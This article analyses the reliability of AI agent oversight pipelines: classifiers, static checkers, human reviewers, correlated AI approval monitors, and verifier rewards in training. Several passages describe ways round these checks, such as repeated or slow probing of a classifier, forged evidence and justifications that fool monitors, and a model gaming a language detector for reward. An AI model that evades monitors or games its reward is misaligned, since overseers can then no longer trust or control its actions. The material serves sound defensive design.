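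The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
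| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both the classifier and the person approve it, the pair stops 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and somebody had to answer every prompt to find them.

The result is far worse if the person can overrule the classifier. If every blocked command goes to a person for the final decision, the pair stops only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13.0%. Reviewers like these would approve most of the commands the classifier blocked. Real reviewers would probably do better, since they would know that the classifier had objected and would see fewer prompts, but the study didn't test this.

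Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the testers differed from the owners of real code. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and an owner might recognize a wrong folder that a stranger would miss. But the testers also had advantages. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while the real mistakes in Anthropic's incident log were often subtle. Owners probably do better than 13.6% on average, but there is no good reason to assume they come near 89%.

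Data from real use suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

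### What a sound checker saves

In the running example, suppose the only other check is a classifier with auto mode's error rates. It could examine all 10,000 actions or only the 3,070 that the static checker could not certify.

| Who decides | Actions to examine | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, without the static checker | 10,000 | 17 | 40 |
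| Classifier, after the static checker | 3,070 | 17 | 12 |
| Person like the testers, after the static checker | 3,070 | 86 | Not measured |

With the static checker, the classifier examines 6,930 fewer actions and raises 28 fewer false alarms. The number of misses doesn't change, because the classifier still has to examine all 100 harmful actions. Among the earlier checkers, only the monitor's sound verdicts reduce misses, because the monitor can also reject actions.

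The static checker may prevent fewer than 28 false alarms, because it certifies the simplest actions, which the classifier would probably have passed anyway. If all 40 false alarms were among the 3,070 harder actions, the static checker would save work but prevent no false alarms.

### What the reviewer should see

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier missed more harmful actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

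OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design, in which a second agent reviews requests by the company's coding agent, Codex, to leave the sandbox, the restricted area where it works. The reviewer sees tool outputs and the messages Codex shows the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up. It could therefore check who owns a job, but it could also be exposed to hostile text in a file. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs on the same cases.

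A compromise is to give the reviewer facts that trusted code has collected. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether any exists. Anthropic added this kind of context after the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

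The reviewer also needs to know where an instruction came from. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, when it is still clear that an agent chose it. Instructions from real users can also get lost. If a user writes "don't push" early in a long session, Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens the conversation, and the classifier will no longer see it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

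The wording of the request can affect how well human reviewers judge a case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs on which an AI system had declined to decide. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. Judging photographs is very different from judging shell commands, but the result suggests a sensible default for the request, which is to state that the judge could not decide and list the files the command would delete, without showing the judge's tentative verdict.

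Medical studies of deferral look more encouraging than the tester study, but they leave this question open. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, trained a system to choose between an AI's reading of a scan and a clinician's. For breast cancer screening, the system reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. The study used readings that clinicians had already made, so it couldn't measure how they would behave if a machine sent them only the difficult scans.

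### Repeated denials and missing reviewers

Here too, each resubmission gives the agent another chance. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that tried something harmful in three different ways would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that has blocked one version of a command will often block the next. Still, the pipeline can't rely on the agent's good faith indefinitely, and a limit on denials determines when it stops doing so.

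The limits work differently in the two products:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| Then | Asks the user to approve actions | Stops the turn |

A fixed limit on total denials doesn't suit very long sessions, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent reaches 20 denials after about 5,000 checked actions. A moving window avoids that, but it permits slow probing. An agent that makes one forbidden request in every six never has more than 9 denials in 50 reviews, so it could continue for as long as the turn lasts. A designer could use both, with a total limit that grows with the length of the session.

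The rule also needs to cover what happens when the agent reaches a limit and nobody is there. Anthropic's original design ended the run. Under the current rules, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which saves the rest of a long overnight job. But an unattended agent can then collect any number of denials without being stopped. The original rule was safer for work where a single miss would be serious.

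According to Anthropic, auto mode treats missing verdicts differently from explicit denials. If its server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, auto mode denies the action, and it stops the turn after ten such responses in a row. An unattended run then ends with an error, whereas even a long series of explicit denials can't stop such a run. Codex also separates timeouts from denials, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove that an action is unsafe.

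### How much to send to people

The best way to protect human reviewers is to send them very little. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other 3. Under manual approval, people would have received all 720 requests.

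A person who gets 3 questions instead of 720 can spend several minutes on each. But they never see the 713 approved requests, and the reviewing agent can make mistakes. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their authority.

If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer. An operator can allow a specific command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, or give the agent a scratch folder. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` also reduces review requests, but mostly because those commands are no longer checked.

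In the running example, the judge abstained on 434 of the 734 undecided actions, and 10 of those 434 are harmful. As before, a miss costs $1,000, blocking a harmless action costs $20, and a human review costs $2. Blocking all 434 actions would cost 424 × $20 = $8,480. Reviewing them would cost $868, plus $1,000 for each harmful action the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper if the reviewer misses less than 76% of the harmful actions, assuming the reviewer never blocks a harmless one.

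| Undecided actions | Harmful | Cost of blocking all | Cost of reviewing all, before misses | Reviewer must catch at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge abstained: 434 | 10 | $8,480 | $868 | 24% |
| Timeout: 300 | 40 | $5,200 | $600 | 89% |

With these figures, the operator should block the timeouts or return them to the agent for a simpler script, and send only the judge's abstentions to human reviewers. A reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers doesn't reach even the 24%, so the operator needs evidence that their own reviewers do better.

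Operators can measure a reviewer's catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing the reviewer a dangerous command that will not run even if approved. If the reviewer catches all of 3 such commands, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 24%. Claiming a rate above 89% with the same confidence requires 26 catches without a miss. The planted commands should resemble the agent's real mistakes, and some should come late in a shift, when Anthropic's testers did worst.

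Limiting the number of prompts helps but is not enough by itself, because the testers stopped only about 17% even at the start. Asking about larger decisions may help more. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of that gap must come from plans that are merely not what the user wanted, but it suggests that people read the plans. A reviewer could approve a plan that names the folders to be deleted, and the static checker could then check each command against that list.

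The queue also needs a limit and a deadline. Reviewing the 434 abstentions at two minutes each takes one person about 14.5 hours, so on a busy day some will go unanswered. The pipeline should block those requests and tell the agent why. If reviewers knew that unanswered requests went through, they would have little reason to open the difficult ones.

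## Working out the reliability of the whole pipeline

Suppose the operator blocks the 300 timeouts and sends the judge's 434 abstentions to reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful actions they see. The abstentions include 10 harmful actions, and the reviewers miss 2 of them. The judge has already passed 2 others, so 4 of the 100 harmful actions get through. The same calculation works for any checker and any fallback.

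### The general formula

Let w be the share of harmful items that a checker wrongly passes, u the share of harmful items it leaves undecided, and m_F the fallback's miss rate on those undecided items. The pipeline's miss rate is then:

m = w + u · m_F

For harmless items, let w′ be the share that the checker wrongly rejects, u′ the share it leaves undecided, and f_F the fallback's false-alarm rate on them. The pipeline's false-alarm rate is:

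f = w′ + u′ · f_F

If an agent proposes N actions and a share π of them is harmful, the fallback receives N × [πu + (1 − π)u′] items.

If the pipeline fails open, m_F = 1 and f_F = 0, so the miss rate is w + u. If it fails closed, m_F = 0 and f_F = 1, so the miss rate is w and the false-alarm rate is w′ + u′. Together, the static checker, the monitor and the judge have w = 2%, u = 50%, w′ = 0.2% and u′ = 6.9%. Depending on the fallback, the miss rate can range from 2% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 7.1%.

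The formula also shows where a real pipeline misses harmful actions. In Ji and colleagues' stress test of auto mode, w was 35.9% because file edits skipped the classifier, so even a perfect classifier could not have brought the miss rate below 35.9%.

The fallback's workload depends mostly on the number of harmless actions. If 0.1% of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 1%, the fallback would receive about 695 actions instead of 734. But only 5 of them would be harmful, so a reviewer would see one harmful action in about 140 instead of one in 15.

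The operator has to measure m_F on the items that reach the fallback, which are usually harder than average. Suppose a fallback classifier misses 10% of the easier half of harmful actions and 24% of the harder half, or 17% overall. If an earlier checker correctly rejects the easier half, the pipeline's miss rate is 0.5 × 24% = 12%. Using the overall figure of 17% would give 8.5%, which is too low.

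A stage's miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. The reasoning stage of auto mode released about 11% of the harmful actions that the fast filter had flagged in real sessions. When Anthropic tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% after the fast filter to 5.7% after both stages, so the reasoning stage released about 4% of the flagged attempts. An operator who measured the reasoning stage only on the synthetic attempts would underestimate its miss rate on harmful actions in real sessions by almost two-thirds.

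### Shortcut or double approval

An operator can combine the static checker with a classifier in two ways. In a shortcut, any action the static checker passes runs immediately, and the classifier decides the rest. In double approval, an action runs only if both pass it, so an abstention blocks it.

Suppose a flaw in the static checker makes it pass 1 of the 100 harmful actions, and the classifier has auto mode's error rates of 17% and 0.4%.

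| | Shortcut | Double approval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that pass | 1 + 99 × 0.17 = 17.8 | 1 × 0.17 = 0.17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2,970 × 0.004 = 12 | 2,970 + 6,930 × 0.004 = 2,998 |

The figure of 0.17 assumes that the classifier and the static checker make their errors independently. If the classifier always missed the same action as the static checker, 1 harmful action would pass, still far fewer than 17.8. Requiring both to approve never lets through more harmful actions than the better of the two would alone.

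A shortcut also lets one component suppress another's warning. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but its low-fuel warning took effect only if both main fuel computers had failed. The computer in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, but it still counted as healthy. Investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

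### Why two failure rates don't simply multiply

Littlewood and Rushby began with a similar problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. It has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. Double approval has the same structure, because either checker can stop the action.

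Experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 may therefore fail together more often than the one in a million that multiplying their failure rates would give.

Suppose 10% of demands are hard, each system fails on 1% of the hard ones, and neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on 0.1% of all demands. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01² = 1 in 100,000 demands, ten times the product of their overall failure rates. In general, the joint failure rate is that product plus the covariance of the two systems' failure probabilities across demands, and the covariance is very hard to estimate.

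Overseers can also be more likely to miss the cases that a checker misses. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, people approved 95% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 86% of all the dangerous commands.

### Multiplying by the probability of a flaw

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the simpler system is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A system is imperfect if it would fail on at least one demand.

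Let A be the classifier and B the static checker, used in double approval. Let pA be the share of harmful actions that A misses and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Then:

P(a harmful action gets through)

= P(A misses it and B misses it)

≤ P(A misses it and B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The inequality holds because B can miss the action only if it is imperfect. The bound is conservative because it treats an imperfect B as missing everything that A misses.

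The multiplication in the last step is valid because whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, settled before the action arrives. If we already know that A misses 17% of harmful actions, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that A will miss the next one. That chance would change if we learned that B had failed on this particular action, because the failure would suggest that the action was hard.

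With pA = 0.17 and pB = 0.01, the bound is 0.17 × 0.01 = 0.0017, or 0.17 misses per 100 harmful actions. The earlier figure for double approval was the same, but it assumed independent errors and a checker known to pass 1 harmful action in 100. The bound needs no assumption about how errors overlap, and it applies to a checker that has a 99% chance of never passing a harmful action. The pipeline would most likely never miss one, but there is a 1% chance that it would miss up to 17 in every 100.

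A particular checker either has a flaw or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret pB as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple system with thorough formal verification. A new checker for shell scripts has no comparable track record, so justifying even a pB of 1% would take strong evidence from planted violations, automated searches and independent checkers.

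The argument also assumes that the choice of actions doesn't depend on flaws in B, the static checker. An agent that finds such a flaw may look for a version of the exploit that the classifier also misses. In the worst case, pA rises to 1 and the bound becomes pB, or 1%. That is still much better than the classifier alone, but the classifier no longer contributes anything.

### Why the bound fails for a shortcut

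In a shortcut, a harmful action gets through if either checker misses it, so the first line of the derivation, which requires both to miss it, is wrong. If the static checker is perfect, it abstains on every harmful action, the classifier decides alone, and 17% get through. If we include the 1% chance that the static checker is imperfect and passes every harmful action, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.17 = 17.8%. A more trustworthy static checker can lower this only to 17%.

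The bound is equally useless if both checkers examine every action but abstentions count as passes. A protection system is perfect only if it stops every demand it should stop. A checker that is sound in passing may never give a wrong verdict, but if the pipeline lets undecided actions through, the checker does not stop any harmful action on which it abstains. It is certainly imperfect in this sense, so pB = 1 and the bound is pA. The static checker in the running example never rejects anything, so it would have no effect unless the pipeline blocked actions on which it abstained.

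### When the two numbers are uncertain

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the uncertainties about them can be correlated. Suppose an assessor isn't sure whether the developers understood the specification. If they did, pA is 4% and pB is 0.2%. If they didn't, pA is 30% and pB is 1.8%. With even odds, the averages are 17% and 1%, as before. But the average of the two products pA × pB is 0.27%, about 60% more than the 0.17% from multiplying the averages.

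Littlewood and Rushby argue that this link comes from faults common to both systems, and they account for it with a separate term, C, the probability of such a fault. The bound becomes C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C.

In an AI pipeline, C could easily be the largest term in the bound. The classifier and the static checker might both rely on the same record of which folder belongs to the project. If there is a 0.5% chance that this record is wrong in a way that makes both fail, the bound rises from 0.17% to 0.67%. Improving the classifier would then help much less than giving one of the two a different way to identify the folder.

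*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't require knowing how the two beliefs are linked. The 52 real cases behind auto mode's miss rate support 97.5% confidence that the rate is below 30%. If an assessor is also 95% confident that pB is below 1%, they can be at least 92.5% confident that double approval misses fewer than 0.3% of harmful actions.

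That doesn't put a useful limit on the average miss rate, because the rate could be much higher in the remaining 7.5% of cases. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues give an example in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017). An assessor is 95% confident that one system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the other's chance of being imperfect is below 1%. The best guaranteed limit on the average failure rate is still about 5%, since both systems might always fail in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures are no worse than 1 in 1,000 and 10%, the limit falls to about 5 in a million. The limit therefore depends far more on the worst case the assessor can rule out than on the best estimate.

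When neither checker is plausibly perfect, people sometimes round both failure rates up, multiply them, and hope that the rounding covers any dependence. In another paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo instead use an explicit probability that the two systems do no worse than independent ones. For example, suppose two classifiers miss 17% and 10% of harmful actions, and an assessor is 90% sure that the pair is "not worse than independence". If the assessor is right, the pair misses at most 17% × 10% = 1.7% of harmful actions. If not, it could miss as many as the better classifier alone, which is 10%. The average miss rate is then at most 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 2.5%.

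These cautious assumptions can lead to optimistic predictions when an operator updates the estimates with data. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that failures of the ordinary channel can lead to the prediction that the whole system is certainly perfect. This follows from assuming that the other channel, if imperfect, misses everything the ordinary channel misses. If the classifier misses a harmful action and the static checker stops it, the assumption implies that the static checker is perfect, although it may only have got one case right. An operator can use the assumption to calculate a bound before deployment, but shouldn't use it to learn from incidents. Popov also finds that models which record only whether the whole system failed respond poorly to failures of single channels, so the logs should record which checker missed what.

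### A checker that is almost perfect

A single known wrong pass shows that a checker is imperfect. Lean's kernel was imperfect before its 2026 fixes, even though only specially constructed proofs could trigger its bugs. Testing can't establish perfection, because a checker that fails once in a billion cases will pass almost any test. Zhao and colleagues found that, under weak starting assumptions, even endless testing without a failure might not raise confidence in perfection.

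They therefore call a checker quasi-perfect if its failure rate is at most some tiny number ε. Let pB now be the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, both checkers fail together at most as often as B fails, which is at most ε. Otherwise the earlier argument applies. The bound is therefore:

ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

Setting ε to 0 gives the original result. With ε = 0.0001, pA = 0.17 and pB = 0.01, the bound is 0.0018 instead of 0.0017, so allowing rare errors raises it only slightly.

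The designer can choose ε so that a failure is unlikely over the system's whole life. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε must be about 1 in 10,000. An agent pipeline that handled one batch like the running example every day for a year would face 36,500 harmful actions, and the same 99% chance would require an ε of about 3 in 10 million.

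Testing can support a claim of quasi-perfection, but only with a very large number of tests. Using illustrative figures loosely based on an experiment with 27 versions of a program, Zhao and colleagues set ε at 1 in a million and calculated an upper limit on the chance that a program was not quasi-perfect. The limit was 78% before any tests. It was still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure, but fell to 0.014% after 10 million. A pipeline can run that many tests on a fast static checker if it can generate harmful scripts automatically, but the tests have to resemble the actions the checker will check in use.

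### What double approval costs

If either checker can block an action, the pipeline's false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two checkers' rates. Here that sum is 30.4%, and the exact rate is 30.3%. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor can't infer a system's false alarm rate from its perfection in stopping real dangers, so that rate needs a separate estimate. An incomplete checker that blocks whatever it can't decide is bound to raise some false alarms.

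One way to compare arrangements is to multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and add the results. At the earlier costs of $1,000 for a miss and $20 for a false alarm, double approval, with 0.17 misses and 2,998 false alarms per batch, costs about $60,100 per batch, while the shortcut costs about $18,100. Double approval becomes cheaper only when a miss costs more than about $3,400.

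Sometimes a false alarm is dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset because it was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. But the plane really was rolling that fast. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving it correct would not have helped. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database could cause similar trouble, so the harm from blocking depends on when it happens.

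### Monitors that read the same evidence

Few pipelines have a checker that is close to perfect for every kind of action. Many use several language models instead. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured which models fail together when checking an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

The study used three sources of evidence: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Each of four small open-weight models checked each source, which made twelve monitors. Every monitor saw the proposed payment, the agent's written justification and one source, and either approved or rejected the payment. Attacks were meant either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked. A monitor counted as reliably fooled if an attack fooled it on at least half of the payments the attack targeted.

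Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before running the models, a practice called pre-registration. The pilot used a single list of all the groups of monitors that failed together, regardless of how they had been fooled. Two groups on that list covered all twelve monitors. Under the classical theory, this means that no approval rule can be both safe and useful. Under the pre-registered criteria, this result stopped the planned larger study.

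The pilot data suggested keeping separate lists for the two directions, approving frauds and blocking correct payments. Zanolini pre-registered this idea and tested it on 6,560 new cases. Attacks that got frauds approved came through a forged or altered source and reliably fooled only the monitors that read it. Using the same underlying model in two monitors didn't make them noticeably more likely to fail together. Attacks that got correct payments blocked mostly came through the agent's justification, which every monitor read, and some of these attacks fooled 8 to 10 of the twelve monitors. They stopped working when Zanolini hid the justification.

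This pattern favors counting the sources behind the approvals over counting the approvals themselves. Four monitors read each source, so one forged source can produce four wrong approvals, and a simple vote must require at least five to be safe. But if an attack makes ten monitors reject a correct payment, only two approvals remain and the payment fails the vote. If those two monitors read different sources, the payment still passes under a rule that requires approvals from two sources.

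| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The source rule and the best weighted vote were equally safe, each approving about 0.1% of frauds. The difference between them met the pre-registered criterion.

The pre-registered worst-case test failed, however. A rule can be both safe and useful against every attack only if

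A ∪ R ≠ M

for every group A that an attack can fool into approving and every group R that an attack can fool into rejecting, where M is the set of all monitors. In other words, no such pair of groups may cover every monitor. One blocking attack fooled ten of the twelve, and the two left over both read the invoice. If only those two approve, the payment may be a correct one under a blocking attack, or a fraud with a forged invoice. The approvals and rejections look the same in both cases, so no rule can get both right. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did.

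Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, fixed the problem for all the measured attacks. The engine is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the supplier's record, so wording can't change its decision. Under the attack that had broken the twelve, the engine still approved, so approvals came from two sources. With the engine included, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The engine reads the same record as four of the language models, but it keeps approving when an attack has made all four reject. In a plain vote, it would still be outvoted if an attack made most of the monitors reject.

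The advantage in the table may not hold for stronger models. In later tests that were not pre-registered, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted every blocking attack carried over from the small models. On a pool of those two models, the rules that required approvals from two sources but not all three made no errors, so the test couldn't distinguish source counting from a suitable vote. Requiring every monitor to approve still blocked 31% of correct payments. Forged evidence still fooled every monitor that read it and no others, however capable the monitors were.

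All the measurements come from one synthetic task with three sources that were independent by design. An attacker who corrupts two sources defeats the rule, and two sources that draw on the same database count as one. Still, the finding about shared evidence should matter for most pipelines. Three strong models that read the same transcript of an agent's session share one source. An operator would probably gain more by having one of them inspect the file system directly than by adding a fourth model.

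### What an execution and a refusal tell you

A payment goes through under the source rule only if monitors on two sources approve it. If no attack can fool monitors on two sources into approving, a payment that goes through must be correct. A refusal shows only that the necessary approvals didn't arrive. The payment may be fraudulent, but a monitor may also have timed out, or an attack may have caused most of the monitors to reject it.

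Even explicit rejections can be weak evidence that a payment is bad. One attack produced ten rejections out of twelve on correct payments. Rejections would show that a payment is bad only if they came from a group that no attack can fool into rejecting correct ones.

The running example has the same asymmetry. Under double approval with one flaw in the static checker, about 6,900 actions run, of which an average of 0.17 are harmful. About 3,100 are blocked, and 97% of those are harmless, so an operator who treated every blocked action as an attempt to cause harm would nearly always be wrong.

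### The arrangements compared

The table applies the formula to the 10,000 actions. "Classifier" means a classifier with auto mode's error rates, and "three checkers" means the static checker, the monitor and the judge. Reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions unless the row gives another figure, and never block a harmless one. The third column assumes that the static checker passes one harmful action, equally likely to be any of the 100, and that the classifier's errors are independent of the static checker's error. The costs assume a sound static checker, $1,000 per miss, $20 per false alarm and $2 per review.

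| Arrangement | Misses, static checker sound | Misses, one wrong pass | False alarms | Items for review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Classifier alone | 17 | 17 | 40 | 0 | $17,800 |
| Static checker, rest blocked | 0 | 1 | 2,970 | 0 | $59,400 |
| Shortcut: static checker, classifier decides the rest | 17 | 17.8 | 12 | 0 | $17,200 |
| Double approval: static checker and classifier | 0 | 0.2 | 2,998 | 0 | $60,000 |
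| Double approval, reviewers decide the rest | 20 | 20.1 | 0 | 3,098 | $26,200 |
| Three checkers, rest passed | 52 | 52.5 | 22 | 0 | $52,400 |
| Three checkers, rest blocked | 2 | 3.0 | 706 | 0 | $16,100 |
| Three checkers, reviewers decide all undecided actions | 12 | 12.9 | 22 | 734 | $13,900 |
| Three checkers, timeouts blocked, reviewers decide the judge's abstentions | 4 | 5.0 | 282 | 434 | $10,500 |
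| The same, with reviewers who catch 13.6% | 10.6 | 11.5 | 282 | 434 | $17,100 |

When the actions that double approval blocks go to reviewers, misses rise from 0 to 20, because the reviewers can release an action that a checker stopped. The bound pA × pB no longer applies to a pipeline with this review step.

At these prices, the cheapest arrangement uses all three checkers, blocks actions whose checks time out, and has good reviewers decide the cases where the judge abstains. If the reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, blocking every undecided action is cheaper. If the static checker has one wrong pass, double approval becomes the cheapest arrangement once a miss costs more than about $16,000. That threshold falls to about $1,600 if the agent can usually rewrite a blocked action, because a false alarm then costs $2 instead of $20. An operator can therefore require double approval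 for changes to a production database and use a cheaper arrangement for everything else.

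## Using the verdicts to train a model

A developer can use verdicts to train the agent as well as to decide whether an action runs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, a checker examines each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else.

Training a model on a checker's verdicts changes the items the checker receives, so error rates measured on earlier items may no longer apply. If the checker often times out on long scripts, the model learns to write short ones. If the checker wrongly passes scripts of a certain form, the model may learn to use that form.

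### How a verdict changes the model

A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. For an attempt with reward r, it computes an advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

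A reward of zero is therefore a penalty. If the checker times out on a correct attempt, that attempt gets −0.58, the same as a wrong one. If the checker abstains on all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to avoid a checker's gaps. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that gave zero to every answer written in English. At first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

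### Three treatments of an abstention

When the checker abstains, a developer can give the attempt zero reward, drop it from training, or ask a second judge. The best choice depends on why the checker abstained.

Suppose a model can write in one of three styles, and the checker is always right when it finishes. Style A is correct 80% of the time, and the checker finishes on 95% of its answers. Style B is correct 90% of the time, but the checker finishes on only 60% of its answers. For both styles, timeouts are unrelated to correctness. Style C is correct half the time. The checker finishes on all of its correct answers but times out on all of its wrong ones because they are so convoluted. The second judge sees only the answers that time out, and passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

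| Treatment of timeouts | Style A | Style B | Style C | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 | A |
| Drop the attempt | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
| Second judge | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.55 | B |
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | |

If timeouts get zero reward, style A earns 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and style B earns 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so training favors the less correct style. Dropping timeouts ranks A and B correctly, but it removes the penalty for wrong answers that time out, which makes style C look perfect. In the running example, dropping the 300 timeouts would leave 40 harmful actions without a penalty, while giving them zero reward would penalize the other 260, which are harmless.

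Zero reward is sometimes the right choice even though it favors style A. If the deployed pipeline blocks timeouts and nobody reviews them, style A delivers 76 correct answers per 100 tasks and style B delivers 54. Favoring style A is a mistake if a person or a stronger checker handles the timeouts, or if people will use the model without this checker.

The second judge restores the order of A and B as long as it passes at least about 68% of the correct answers that time out. However, it also passes some wrong answers, which the reward never did before. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge always passes, style C earns 1.00 again.

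Direct evidence on timeouts is scarce. The closest evidence concerns answers that a model didn't finish within its length limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that penalizing such answers acts like noise in the reward. Dropping them helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. A developer can safely drop an attempt if the checker crashed for reasons unrelated to the answer. But if the answer itself can cause the timeout, dropping the attempt gives the model a way to avoid penalties.

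### Mathematics graders that reject correct answers

Many developers train models on mathematics problems with a rule-based grader, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular graders on answers from a reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but on average they passed only 86% of the correct answers. For example, a grader may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Most of these rejections mean only that the grader found no match, so they are abstentions that the training code counts as failures.

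The losses were larger on harder problems and for stronger models, whose answers take more varied forms. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the answers in a larger sample of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the answer or the reference as the main cause.

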